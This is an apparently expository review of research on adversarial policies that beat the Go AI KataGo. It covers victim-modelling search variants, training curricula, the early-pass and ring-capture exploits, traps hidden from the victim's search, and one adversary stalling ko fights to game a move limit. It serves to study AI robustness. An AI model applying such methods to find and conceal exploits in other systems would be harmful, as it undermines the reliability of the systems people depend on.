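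Simulating the victim's search takes a lot of extra computation. If the adversary uses 600 visits and simulates the victim with 100 visits at each victim position, Wang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 600 × 100 = 60,000 additional visits per move. That is 6% of the visits used by a victim that searches with a million per move, but nearly 15 times those used by a victim that searches with 4,096. Simulating the 4,096-visit victim in full would take about 2.5 million visits per move.

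Tseng and colleagues' definition of robustness requires the adversary to use no more computation per move than its victim. Full simulation always breaks this limit, because the adversary has to run the victim's search many times for each move while the victim runs it once. To stay within the limit, an adversary with 600 visits could give each simulated search only about 6 visits against a 4,096-visit victim, or about 1,600 against a million-visit victim.

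Partial simulation could add relatively little computation during training. By the end of the cyclic-adversary's training, its victim was using 131,072 visits per move. Simulating that victim with 10 visits would have added about 6,000 visits to each adversary turn, less than 5% of the victim's visits per move. Wang and colleagues suggest that partial simulation might improve training against victims that search heavily, but they trained both of their main adversaries with A-MCTS-S.

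### Learning to predict the victim

A network could learn to predict the move the victim chooses after searching, so that the adversary would not have to run the victim's search. Wang and colleagues proposed this method as A-MCTS-VM, for "victim model", but did not test it. They would take a copy of the victim's network and train it further to predict the victim's moves in games against the adversary. The adversary would then search as in A-MCTS-S but sample the victim's moves from the retrained copy.

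If the victim answered the trap 80% of the time after searching, the predictor could learn that rate from past games. The adversary would then value the trap correctly with one network call per victim position, the same number as A-MCTS-S. The predictor would also learn from the unusual positions that the adversary creates, whereas the victim's policy head learned from KataGo's games against itself.

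Copying the victim's network requires access to its weights, which the gray-box rules do not allow. The attacker could instead train a predictor from random weights using only the victim's moves, but this would take many games. Bui and colleagues successfully imitated victims in continuous-control games using tens of millions of time steps, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to need more. The attacker would also have to keep training the predictor as the adversary's strategy changes, because those changes lead to new positions in which the victim's replies are unknown.

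Some evidence from outside Go suggests that searching with an opponent model improves learning. *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) extends Expert Iteration, in which a network learns to imitate the results of its own search. In BRExIt, the network also learns to predict the opponent's moves, and the search shifts the opponent's moves towards a model that is either given in advance or learned. Against a set of fixed test agents, BRExIt produced better players than ordinary Expert Iteration.

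KataGo's network already predicts the opponent's next move, but Wu added this prediction to improve training and never used it to choose moves. Its weight in training was 0.15, compared with 1 for the main policy target.

### What a better model gains in play

The pass-adversary trained only against victims without search, so it clearly tests what happens when the model of the victim becomes wrong. With A-MCTS-S and 200 visits, it won all 160 games against Latest without search. When Wang and colleagues gave Latest 8 visits, the win rate fell to 15.3%. Switching the adversary to A-MCTS-R, without further training, raised the win rate to 87.8%.

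At 8 victim visits, then, most of the failure came from the adversary's inaccurate model of the victim. The passing trick could still work against Latest if the pass-adversary correctly predicted its replies. With 16 victim visits, however, the pass-adversary won only 8% of games even with A-MCTS-R, and with 32 or more it could not exploit Latest. Accurate predictions do not help if the victim avoids the trick and the adversary has no other.

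The 87.8% win rate required about 1,600 visits per move (200 adversary visits with 8 simulated visits each), or 200 times the victim's search. It is still evidence that modeling the victim was a better use of the adversary's computation than searching a larger tree. When Wang and colleagues kept A-MCTS-S and gave the pass-adversary more visits, its win rate against the 8-visit victim did not improve.

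An early version of the cyclic-adversary, trained for 498 million steps against victims with at most 256 visits, also benefited from the better model. Playing with 200 visits against the patched Latest, it won all its games with A-MCTS-R but did less well with A-MCTS-S++. The final cyclic-adversary had trained for 545 million steps and faced much heavier search in training. It did so well with A-MCTS-S that A-MCTS-R brought no improvement at up to 128 victim visits, the most that Wang and colleagues had the compute to simulate in full in this comparison.

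The final adversary may have learned to compensate for its inaccurate model of the victim. A-MCTS-S misrepresents only the victim's moves inside the tree. At the tree's leaves, the adversary's value head estimates the result, and it learned to do so from real games against a victim that searched. In a position that will lead to a trap twenty moves later, its estimate can therefore reflect how often the searching victim escapes. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

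Against heavier search, the adversary still lost some games because its model of the victim was wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 50 games in which the cyclic-adversary used A-MCTS-S++ against a victim with a million visits per move, and it lost nine. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, found that in five of the nine, the adversary had trapped a cyclic group and was winning, but then made a mistake that let the group escape.

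For each of those five games, they took the last position in which the adversary could still have forced a win and let it choose again with 600 visits. With one simulated victim visit, equivalent to A-MCTS-S, the adversary made a losing move in all five. It found a correct move in two positions with 10 simulated visits and in three with 100. A fourth position required 10,000 and the fifth 100,000. Once the adversary found a correct move in a position, it also found one at every higher setting tested.

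If each corrected move had led to a win, the adversary's record would have improved from 41 wins in 50 games to 44 with 100 simulated visits, and to 46 with 100,000. These figures are upper limits, because the adversary would still have had to finish each game, and the test did not check whether A-MCTS-R would have made mistakes in the games that A-MCTS-S++ won. But the repeated failure with one simulated visit makes it unlikely that the original blunders were just bad luck in a randomized search.

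A test on complete games gave a similar but less clear result. An adversary trained for 503 million steps played with 128 visits against a victim with 8,192. Its win rate tended to rise as it simulated more of the victim's search, with some dips. Each setting had only 48 games, so a measured win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

When an adversary using A-MCTS-S wins less often against a victim with more search, part of the decline may come from the victim playing better and part from the adversary predicting its moves less accurately, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A victim that wins comfortably against A-MCTS-S may therefore lose more often to an attacker with a better model of it.

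### How far the adversary should look ahead

A normal Go engine gets stronger with more search, but the cyclic-adversary does not keep improving. Against the patched Latest at 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, in tests of about 150 games per setting. Going beyond 600 did not help and may have reduced its win rate. A-MCTS-S++ did no better than A-MCTS-S, which uses less compute.

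Wang and colleagues infer that the adversary's strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. The adversary's network may already contain much of the plan, since it learned to surround cyclic groups over about a million training games. A few hundred visits may therefore be enough to avoid local mistakes before the capture.

The inaccurate victim model may also be part of the reason. A larger tree contains more victim moves, all sampled from a policy head that plays worse than the real victim. It also relies less on the adversary's value head, which has learned from the real victim's games. An adversary using A-MCTS-S might therefore get worse with more search because it models its opponent as too weak, whereas Joshi's queen-odds engine got worse because it modeled its opponent as too strong. Giving A-MCTS-R more adversary visits would help to separate the two explanations, since its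 victim model does not have this flaw. But against a 4,096-visit victim, each additional adversary visit could require up to 4,096 simulated victim visits.

The adversary also trained with 600 visits, so its network had learned to work with a search of that size. The limit could therefore be specific to this training run rather than common to every attack on KataGo.

### Approximating the best response

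At about the same time, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere developed nearly the same search for a more general purpose. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, wanted to measure how badly a game-playing agent could lose to an opponent trained against it. In game theory, this quantity is the agent's exploitability. For a victim policy π_ν in a two-player zero-sum game, it can be written as

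$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} u(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v^*$$

Here u is the adversary's average result, π_α ranges over all the policies the adversary could use, and v* is the adversary's result when both sides play perfectly. The policy that achieves the maximum is a best response. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, so that v* is 0. If an adversary wins 65% of its games, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

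Finding the exact best response in Go would require examining far too many positions. A trained adversary's score gives a lower limit on the best response's score, because the best response does at least as well. This limit is valid even if the adversary trained with an inaccurate model of the victim, as long as the final score comes from games against the real victim. A poor model can only make the adversary weaker and the limit lower. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest replacing an opponent that is slow to run with a network trained to approximate it, much like the proposed A-MCTS-VM.

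Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, also handles games with hidden information, such as poker. Each search step first samples a complete game state that fits what the player has seen, using the opponent's known policy and Bayes' rule to work out how likely each hidden state is. The algorithm then moves down the tree from that state, choosing its own moves with a rule closely related to PUCT and taking the opponent's moves from the opponent's policy. The rest of the search and the training follow AlphaZero. Go has no hidden information, so the algorithm doesn't need to sample hidden states, and without that step it is close to A-MCTS-S without its special weights.

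Timbers and colleagues first checked the method on opponents whose weaknesses they could calculate or estimate. The games included Connect 4, chess, Go, several forms of poker, the card game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard. Against opponents that moved at random, it usually achieved at least 95% of the best possible reward, and 90% in chess and in two-player limit Texas hold'em. In small versions of Goofspiel and Scotland Yard, it also reached between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact best response against players that approximated perfect play but had stopped learning early enough to remain exploitable.

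The learned adversary did less well against Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit Texas hold'em. It won 1.259 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. An earlier method designed specifically for poker had won 0.522 or 0.763 big blinds per hand, depending on the bets it considered, but about 4 when restricted to checking or calling in the first two rounds of betting. The comparison is not exact, because the experiments used slightly different versions of Slumbot and different betting options, but the learned adversary probably missed a large part of Slumbot's exploitability. An agent that does well against a trained adversary may therefore still have serious weaknesses.

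For Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two agents trained with AlphaZero's method. One agent's value head was trained on the final results of games, as in the original AlphaZero, and the other's on estimates made 25 steps later in the game. Both agents used 800 search steps per move during the attack, but the adversary modelled them in its tree using only the policy head, the same mismatch as when A-MCTS-S faces a searching victim. The adversary trained for 100,000 steps, an eighth of AlphaZero's 800,000. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and four more to train the network.

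The adversary won roughly 20% of its games against the original version and 40% against the other. The original version won only 23.25% of the games the two versions played against each other, so the stronger agent lost more often to an adversary trained against it. Since the adversary's win rates are lower limits, the original version could have weaknesses that the adversary failed to find.

The strength of these victims is uncertain. They were proprietary, and Wang and colleagues could not test them against KataGo or find any games against humans. They estimated the strength of the AlphaZero replica at 800 visits by comparing it with older programs. An estimate based on GNU Go, a weak traditional program, gave a rating of 3174, around the world's top 300. Two estimates based on Pachi, a stronger program, gave 3419 and 3813, compared with 3845 for the best human at the time. Another comparison,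 through several versions of AlphaGo, put the replica slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2016. KataGo with millions of visits is much more clearly superhuman.

The adversary won 20% to 40% of games when it trained against AlphaZero's full search from the start. It did far better when it trained first against AlphaZero with 1 search step, and then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90% for this method. Wang and colleagues read the published curve as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against it with 800 visits.

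## Raising the victim's strength in steps

Wang and colleagues trained their KataGo adversaries on a curriculum of progressively stronger victims. Each adversary moved on to the next victim when its win rate against the current one passed a threshold.

A beginner that always loses learns slowly because the result of each game is no surprise. If its win rate is p, the average information in a result, measured in bits, is

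$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When the adversary wins half its games, each result provides one bit of information. At a win rate of 1%, each result provides 0.08 bits, so about twelve games provide as much information as one game at 50%, and at 0% the results provide none. This calculation leaves out the score and ownership targets, from which the adversary still learns something when it loses, but it can't learn which plans win until it wins some games.

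An attacker can weaken KataGo by using an earlier checkpoint or by allowing it fewer visits. An earlier checkpoint is a different network and may have different weaknesses, so a trick that beats it may not work against Latest. Reducing the visits keeps the same network and removes only the look-ahead that might have corrected its mistakes. Fewer visits also make the adversary's search more accurate, because A-MCTS-S assumes that the victim doesn't search.

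However, reducing the visits does not weaken the victim enough for the start of training. Even with one visit, Latest is about as strong as a weak professional, far too strong for an adversary that starts from random weights and has no easy trick to find. Wang and colleagues therefore used old checkpoints first and varied the visits afterwards.

### The two schedules

The pass-adversary's curriculum had six stages, all against victims without search, and advanced whenever the adversary won more than 50% of its games. It began with checkpoint 127, the strongest of KataGo's 20-block networks, which Wang and colleagues chose because it takes less compute to run than the 40-block ones. The next victims were the 40-block checkpoints 200, 300, 400 and 469, and the last was Latest, which is checkpoint 505. Most of these are spaced roughly evenly through KataGo's training, but checkpoint 469 was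 included only because earlier experiments had used it as the victim.

cp127 is a 20-block network, but without search it was an easy first opponent under the computer scoring rules. It lost every game to a scripted player that made random legal moves and passed when passing would win. An adversary starting from random weights could therefore win some games almost immediately. After Wang and colleagues patched cp127 against passing too early, random play no longer worked, and the only scripted player that beat it mirrored its moves.

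The cyclic-adversary trained only against patched victims, and its curriculum started with a much weaker one. Its first opponent, cp39, had the same 6-block design as the adversary and had trained for 45 million steps, less than 0.4% as many as Latest.

| Stages | Victim | Visits per move | Win rate needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | cp39, cp49, cp63 (6 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 4–5 | cp79 (10 blocks), cp99 (15 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
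| 6 | cp127 (20 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 7–10 | cp200, cp300, cp400, cp469 (40 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 11 | Latest | 1 | 50% |
| 12–21 | Latest | 2, doubling to 1,024 | 75% |
| 22–24 | Latest | 1,600, then 4,096, then 8,192 | 75% |
| 25–28 | Latest | 16,384, doubling to 131,072 | 75% |

Wang and colleagues don't explain why they raised the threshold to 75% when the victim began to search. Tseng and colleagues usually used 75% from the start and switched to 90% for victims with many visits, typically 512 or more, because games against them take much longer to generate. By the formula above, a result carries 0.81 bits at a 75% win rate and 0.47 at 90%. The adversary therefore learns less from each game at the higher threshold, but it can play more games with the same compute.

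The change makes sense at several hundred visits because the adversary's search takes about as much computation per move as 300 visits by the victim. Doubling the victim's visits from 8 to 16 therefore adds only about 3% to the combined computation for one move by each side, while doubling them from 512 to 1,024 adds 63%. There is little reason to delay the next stage when visits are low, but a delay at higher visits saves a lot of compute.

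### How the cyclic-adversary's strategy changed

A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team examined the cyclic-adversary's games at intervals of about a tenth of its training to see what it was learning. Each time, the expert reviewed five games against each of four patched victims: cp39, cp127 and Latest without search, and Latest with 4,096 visits. The adversary won only by capturing an important group whose danger the victim had misjudged.

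Early in training, the adversary won often against cp39 and improved only gradually against the others. The expert could not find a consistent plan in its wins. KataGo's early checkpoints seemed to miscount liberties in many kinds of position, and the adversary captured the stones they left exposed.

By about 220 million training steps, the adversary had a recognisable strategy and consistently beat cp127 and Latest when they played without search. It let the victim build a large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with ko fights and single stones in atari, which the victim could capture on its next move. The victim often made the final mistake by filling one of its last two liberties to keep two groups connected, after which the adversary captured both. The target group was sometimes a ring but more often was not. This strategy won almost no games against Latest with 4,096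 visits.

The adversary mostly captured rings from about 270 million steps onward. This timing fits the curriculum, since Tseng and colleagues date its first success against Latest without search to 227 million steps, and the next stages gave the victim more visits. A trap that the victim could escape until the last move would work less often once the victim looked a few moves ahead. But this was a single training run, so the adversary might also have found the ring strategy by chance.

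The adversary continued to struggle against victims that used search, and at 498 million training steps it had not passed stage 19, in which the victim used 256 visits. It completed the last nine stages, in which the victim's visits rose from 512 to 131,072, by 545 million steps, so they took less than a tenth of the training. Once the adversary could reliably beat a victim with a few hundred visits, further increases added little difficulty, although the games took far longer to generate.

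The adversary's win rate against Latest with 4,096 visits rose suddenly, but its average losing margin had been shrinking gradually before it began to win. The margin can therefore help, along with the win rate, in deciding whether to stop a run that seems stuck, though it might also shrink because the adversary is learning to lose by fewer points without getting closer to winning.

### Hiding the trap from search

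The expert thought the ring captures at 270 million steps failed against search because the victim could detect them without looking far enough ahead. Wang and colleagues measured how far ahead the victim had to look as "moves-to-capture", the number of moves from the last position where the victim could still have won until the adversary captured the ring. They counted along the fastest route to the capture but included any delaying moves the victim had played, since its search might have rated those worthwhile.

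Across 25 wins from games between the adversary saved at 498 million steps and victims with 1,600 visits, the average was 6.36 moves, with a standard deviation of 2.87. Across 25 wins from games between the final adversary and victims with 10 million visits, the average was 8.36 moves, with a standard deviation of 2.69. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise about 1.4% of the time.

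Adding two moves to a capturing sequence makes it much harder for a search to find if nothing guides the search toward it. Suppose the victim's network gives each move in the sequence a 20% probability, and the search divides its visits in those proportions. A three-move sequence then receives about 13 of 1,600 visits, while an eight-move sequence receives only about 26 of 10 million. Real searches revise these proportions as they run, but KataGo's value head usually rates the ring as safe until just before the capture, so evaluating the early moves does little to direct more visits to the sequence.

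The shallowest traps were also the easiest to correct. In six of the 25 games against the 1,600-visit victim, the distance was only three moves, whereas it was never below five against the 10-million-visit victim. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more visits in those six positions. It found a correct move in five of them with 500,000 visits and needed between 1 million and 2.5 million in the sixth. In another five positions, from games the adversary had won against a victim with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

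The comparison changes both players at once, so the difference has two possible explanations. The final adversary may have learned to set deeper traps, or victims with more search may have escaped the shallow traps, leaving only deep ones among the adversary's wins. Wang and colleagues think the second effect must be small because the adversary won about three quarters of its games against the 10-million-visit victim. A simple calculation supports them. Even if the traps in all the games the adversary lost had a distance of zero, the average over all games would be about 6.3, close to the figure for the other set. The adversary's extra training therefore likely explains most of the difference.

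Depth may also explain why the adversary took so long to beat searching victims. Between 270 million and 500 million steps, it often still surrounded the ring with the kos and loose stones of its previous strategy. These had helped against a victim without search, but they frequently kept the distance below the roughly three moves needed to fool a victim with 4,096 visits, so the adversary had to partly abandon them.

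### Forgetting earlier victims

Once victim-play moves on to a stronger victim, it no longer rewards the adversary for beating earlier ones. For much of its training, the pass-adversary won more than 90% of its games against both cp127 and Latest. By the end, it still won nearly every game against Latest, but its win rate against cp127 had fallen to about 22%. Latest is the stronger player, so the pass-adversary had become more specialised rather than better at Go in general.

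The adversary trains on a sliding window of recent data, so it is likely to forget how to beat earlier checkpoints. At the end of the cyclic-adversary's run, the window covered roughly the last 36 million training steps, and all games against old checkpoints had dropped out hundreds of millions of steps earlier. This doesn't matter to an attacker who cares only about the final victim, but it does matter to anyone who wants to use the adversary against other networks or treats its results as evidence about KataGo in general.

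An adversary can also stop beating an old victim because its new strategy does not work against that victim. The cyclic-adversary's win rate against cp39 began to fall at about 220 million steps, when the adversary began surrounding a large group with loose stones. The expert doubted that cp39 recognized the danger. When far ahead, cp39 tends to make safe captures even when other moves would gain more points, as human beginners do, and some of those captures happened to rescue the group. Latest usually ignored the loose stones and played where it predicted a larger gain.

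Wang and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training one adversary against cp127 and another against Latest, then playing each against both. Each did better against the victim it had trained against, whatever the number of visits. They conclude that different checkpoints have unique vulnerabilities. But the vulnerabilities may overlap somewhat, because in their main run, ring attacks that worked against Latest also worked well against cp127, though not against cp39. The early attacks on cp39 did poorly against both later networks.

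If exploits transfer so unevenly, the early stages of the cyclic run probably taught the adversary general skills, such as keeping groups alive and surrounding an opponent's stones. The adversary later changed its plan for winning at least twice. But general skill alone is not enough. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from Latest's weights, its win rate against Latest stayed flat for 50 million steps, by which time their other adversaries had clearly improved. It might have improved with more training, but a strong Go player was not an obviously better starting point than a weak one.

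### Steps that are too large

Tseng and colleagues nearly always started training from an earlier adversary that could already play, so they could often skip the victim's old checkpoints and begin against its final version at a low visit count. Their records include cases where the curriculum advanced too quickly.

The clearest failure came in the fourth round of alternately retraining a victim and attacking it again. The adversary moved from a half-retrained copy of the victim with 128 visits to the fully retrained victim with 64. Its win rate was 3% and did not seem to be rising. It then trained for longer against the half-retrained copy, but still won only 5% of games when it returned to the fully retrained victim. It made progress once the fully retrained victim started at 4 visits.

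Tseng and colleagues suspect that they could have skipped the half-retrained copy, which would have saved 420 of the round's 1,195 V100 GPU-days. (A V100 GPU-day is one day of work by one Nvidia V100 chip.) The copy did not prepare the adversary for the finished victim, but reducing the finished victim's visits did. In later rounds, they used only the finished victim and started it at very low visits.

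Even doubling the victim's visits can be too large a step. The gift-adversary, named after a trick in which the victim gives away two stones, attacked a KataGo network from December 2023. Its win rate dropped sharply when the victim went from 4 visits to 8, and it then learned very little. Tseng and colleagues added stages at 5, 6 and 7 visits, after which doubling worked again. Much later, the curriculum moved from 128 visits to 256 too early. They moved it back, and to their surprise the win rate recovered with no apparent harm to later progress, so a premature step can waste compute without ruining the run.

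### When the win rate is misleading

A curriculum advances based on the win rate measured during training, which can be wrong. In one run, Tseng and colleagues' script estimated the win rate from an unrepresentative sample of games and advanced the victim to 1,024 visits too soon. They returned the victim to 256 visits when they noticed the error.

Training stopped each game at 900 moves on a full-sized board and scored the position as it stood. The gift-adversary learned to raise its win rate by keeping ko fights going until the limit. Tseng and colleagues worried that it was stopping games while ahead in positions it would have gone on to lose. They began counting unfinished games as losses, which reduced the share of unfinished games from 59% to 22%. They then penalized unfinished games more heavily than any normal loss, and the share fell to zero.

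A third error arose because the victim's settings differed between training and evaluation. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against a Go program they had built on a vision transformer, a different network design from KataGo's. When the curriculum reached 1,024 visits, the adversary's win rate was about 14 percentage points higher in training than in evaluation. After they corrected the victim's settings, the adversary won less often, so they returned the victim to 256 visits. The curriculum later reached 1,024 again. They didn't mind spending longer at low visits because those games take less compute and success tends to carry over to higher visits.

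### Coarse and fine schedules

A coarse schedule trains the adversary against only the final victim, doubling the victim's visits. A fine schedule also trains it against intermediate networks. Two of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries allow a nearly direct comparison, because both started from the same earlier adversary and attacked KataGo networks of the same design.

The continuous-adversary had a finer training schedule than the big-adversary. It first trained against a KataGo network from August 2023 that used one visit, and Tseng and colleagues replaced this victim with newer checkpoints as they were released. By December, it had trained against 17 networks, many of them only at 256 visits. The big-adversary, named after the large rings it captures, trained against a single network from May 2024, whose visits started at 16 and doubled repeatedly up to 1,024.

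The big-adversary's coarse schedule seems to have worked better. Against the December 2023 network with 65,536 visits, the big-adversary won 35% of games and the continuous-adversary 27%, even though only the continuous-adversary had trained to attack that network. The continuous-adversary also used more compute, 1,098 V100 GPU-days beyond its starting point compared with 293 for the big-adversary. Tseng and colleagues guess that the long schedule slowed the continuous-adversary down and that it happened to settle on a narrow form of the ring attack that was hard to improve. The two runs also had different victims and training settings, so the schedule may not be the main reason for the difference in win rates.

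In a similar comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic-adversary further against a KataGo network from early 2023 and then against a newer one from May. This produced a higher win rate against the newer network than starting again with that network alone at one visit. They don't give the results or compute for the schedule without the intermediate network, so the advantage may have come from additional training.

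Tseng and colleagues also asked why some adversaries remain effective against victims that use far more visits than those they trained against, while others do not. Their six examples include an adversary from the ninth round of retraining and attack. Two others attacked the same final victim without having faced its earlier versions: the atari-adversary, which leaves many of its own stones in atari, and the stall-adversary, which begins by passing. In the table, "early" means that training started from the cyclic-adversary's checkpoint at 227 million steps, and "late" means that it started from the finished cyclic-adversary or one of its descendants.

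| Adversary | Start | Intermediate networks | Total V100 GPU-days, including the start | Effective at much higher visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | Late | Yes, in earlier rounds | 7,337 | Yes |
| continuous-adversary | Late | Yes | 4,476 | Yes |
| big-adversary | Late | No | 3,671 | Yes |
| stall-adversary | Late | No | 2,434 | No |
| gift-adversary | Early | No | 1,865 | No |
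| atari-adversary | Early | No | 1,401 | No |

Both adversaries that trained against intermediate networks remained effective, but so did the big-adversary, which had a coarse schedule. The stall-adversary failed despite having a similar start and schedule to the big-adversary. Every successful adversary used more total compute than every failed one, which supports one of Tseng and colleagues' explanations, that the successful adversaries trained for longer. With only six runs against several different victims, the pattern could still be a coincidence. No run combined an early start with a fine schedule, so the table can't separate the effect of intermediate networks from that of a late start.

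Neither group reports training an adversary against KataGo without a curriculum, so the evidence that one is necessary comes mainly from the AlphaZero experiments and the failed jumps in difficulty. Neither reports comparing 50% and 75% thresholds in otherwise identical runs. No one repeated the 28-stage curriculum from new random weights to see whether adversaries usually find the ring attack or whether this one found it by chance.

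## Testing whether the adversary has found an exploit

A high win rate against KataGo could mean that the adversary has found a weakness or that it is the better Go player, so Wang and colleagues also have it play a third player.

### A loop of three players

The test requires three results: the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. Wang and colleagues use a human amateur as the baseline.

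Differences in strength can't produce this loop. Suppose a single number r describes each player's strength, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their numbers, as on the Elo scale:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_B - r_A)/400}}$$

If a single rating r described each player's strength, player A would win more than half its games against player B only if r_A were greater than r_B. But the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats an amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. No set of ratings can produce this loop, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. At least one of the results must therefore depend on how two particular players match up. KataGo is expected to beat an amateur, and the adversary's odd moves make its loss to one unsurprising, so the adversary's win over KataGo is the result that needs a special explanation.

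The loop does not show where the weakness is. An adversary could complete it by exploiting a scoring rule or the code around the network, as happened with the seki trick against the patched KataGo. To locate the weakness, researchers must change one thing about the victim and see whether the adversary still wins.

Wang and colleagues report no games between the victim, Latest, and the amateurs who beat the adversaries, so the evidence that Latest would beat those amateurs comes from ratings. This gap in the evidence is small, because a slightly weaker KataGo network ranks among Europe's best players on KGS even without search.

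### The pass-adversary and the rules

The pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search. If it had won by being stronger at Go, its Elo rating would be about 1,200 points above Latest's, at roughly 3950, which is higher than any human has reached. Yet one of the paper's authors, a Go novice, beat it overwhelmingly as both Black and White.

Wang and colleagues examined another 250 games to see how the adversary won. Latest passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After Latest's final move in every game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, Latest predicted that it would win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score to within about two points, so the scoring was not too hard for a neural network to learn.

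Lan and colleagues raised the objection that Latest lost only because of a quirk in the scoring and would have won under human rules. A related suggestion is that Latest passed because it had learned, or been configured, to end games the way people do.

KataGo has features for playing people, such as friendlyPassOk, which encourages it to pass when the game seems nearly over. But Wang and colleagues disabled them, and most of their games used a KataGo command that does not support them. KataGo had also trained on the computer scoring rules. Wu privately estimated that these rules made up "a few %" of the training data, or 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differ only in ways irrelevant to the attack. That share is modest, but KataGo scores the board automatically under every rule set it supports, without input from the players on which stones are dead.

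The effect of search also counts against the idea that Latest passed because it was following human custom. When a search reaches two consecutive passes, it uses the actual result under the rules instead of the network's estimate. With 32 or more visits, the trick no longer worked on Latest. If Latest had been passing out of courtesy, looking a few moves ahead would have given it no reason to stop.

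Latest's early pass is therefore a real mistake under the rules it was trained and configured to use, and Wu independently confirmed that the attack works. But the attack only reveals a flaw in how the network applies one set of rules, and gives little evidence about how well it handles fighting between stones.

### The patch as a causal test

Latest might have lost even without passing early, perhaps because the adversary's strange arrangement of stones had badly confused the network. To test this, Wang and colleagues prevented the early pass and left the network unchanged.

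After KataGo finishes searching, the patch sets the probability of passing to zero until KataGo has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The patch also forbids moves inside that territory, because an engine that can't pass might otherwise fill in its own safe areas until it lost them.

The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against patched Latest in one test and all 1,600 in another. If its true win rate were even 0.2%, it would lose all 2,600 games less than 1% of the time. The patch did not make KataGo stronger in general, and probably made it slightly weaker. Against the original, patched Latest won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

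The pass-adversary's wins therefore depended on the early pass. The patch is a poor permanent fix because it relies on hand-written knowledge of Go and makes KataGo play on in games that are clearly over, which annoys human opponents. It was mainly useful for forcing the next adversary to find a different exploit.

### A ring capture from start to finish

The cyclic-adversary trained against patched victims, and Wang and colleagues checked that it never wins with the passing trick. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analyzed a typical win on the project website's *Game analysis* page. In that game, the victim, Patched Latest, plays Black with 1,600 visits, and the adversary, saved at 498 million training steps, plays White with 600 visits.

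White first gets Latest to surround a small group. White's opening moves are poor, and by move 9 Latest puts its chance of winning above 90%. At move 20, White starts to build a group in one quarter of the board, in a shape called a square four that players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere White stays near the edge and lets Latest dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because Latest judges its position there safe enough to ignore some of White's moves.

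At move 74, White begins using its "dead" stones to help encircle the black stones around them. Over more than 100 moves, White gets Latest to join those black stones into an isolated ring in the top left, while gradually closing in on it.

Latest could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin until White's move 189. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a move that saved it. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Latest cannot make up for losing the ring, and White wins by 83.5 points.

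Latest usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. In another game on the same page, where Latest used 4,096 visits, the estimate swung during a ko fight from 91% on move 248 to below 1% on move 250, above 99% on move 254, below 1% on move 266, 99% on move 268 and below 1% on move 272. The adversary captured the ring on move 273.

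The adversary's losses suggest that it can win only by capturing a ring. Pelrine reviewed ten of them, and in every one the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four games the adversary could have captured the ring but let it escape. In the other six Latest broke out, usually with moves that a player would also make to finish off a won game, so Latest may not have detected the threat.

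When the trap fails, the adversary loses by a wide margin. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, shows four games that the adversary lost to Latest with 4,096 or 10 million visits. The margins were 127.5, 155.5, 231.5 and 282.5 points, on a board of 361 points. This adversary gives up most of the board to attempt a single capture, whereas one that won through general strength would lose some games narrowly.

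### How reliable the win rates are

The table gives the results of the finished cyclic-adversary, which used 600 visits per move throughout. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for each win rate.

| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched Latest | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Latest | 1 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
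| Patched Latest | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 94–97% |
| Latest | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| Latest | 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Latest | 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

These are Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come directly from the probabilities of winning different numbers of games. For 36 wins in 50, the lower end is the win rate p_L at which an adversary would have only a 2.5% chance of winning 36 games or more, and the upper end is the rate p_U at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of winning 36 or fewer:

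$$\sum_{k=36}^{50} \binom{50}{k} p_L^{\,k} (1-p_L)^{50-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{36} \binom{50}{k} p_U^{\,k} (1-p_U)^{50-k} = 0.025$$

The solutions are about 58% and 84%. The adversary therefore very probably wins more than half its games against Latest with 10 million visits, but its true win rate could be anywhere between these two values. An appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper gives 76.7% for the same matchup, which is within this range.

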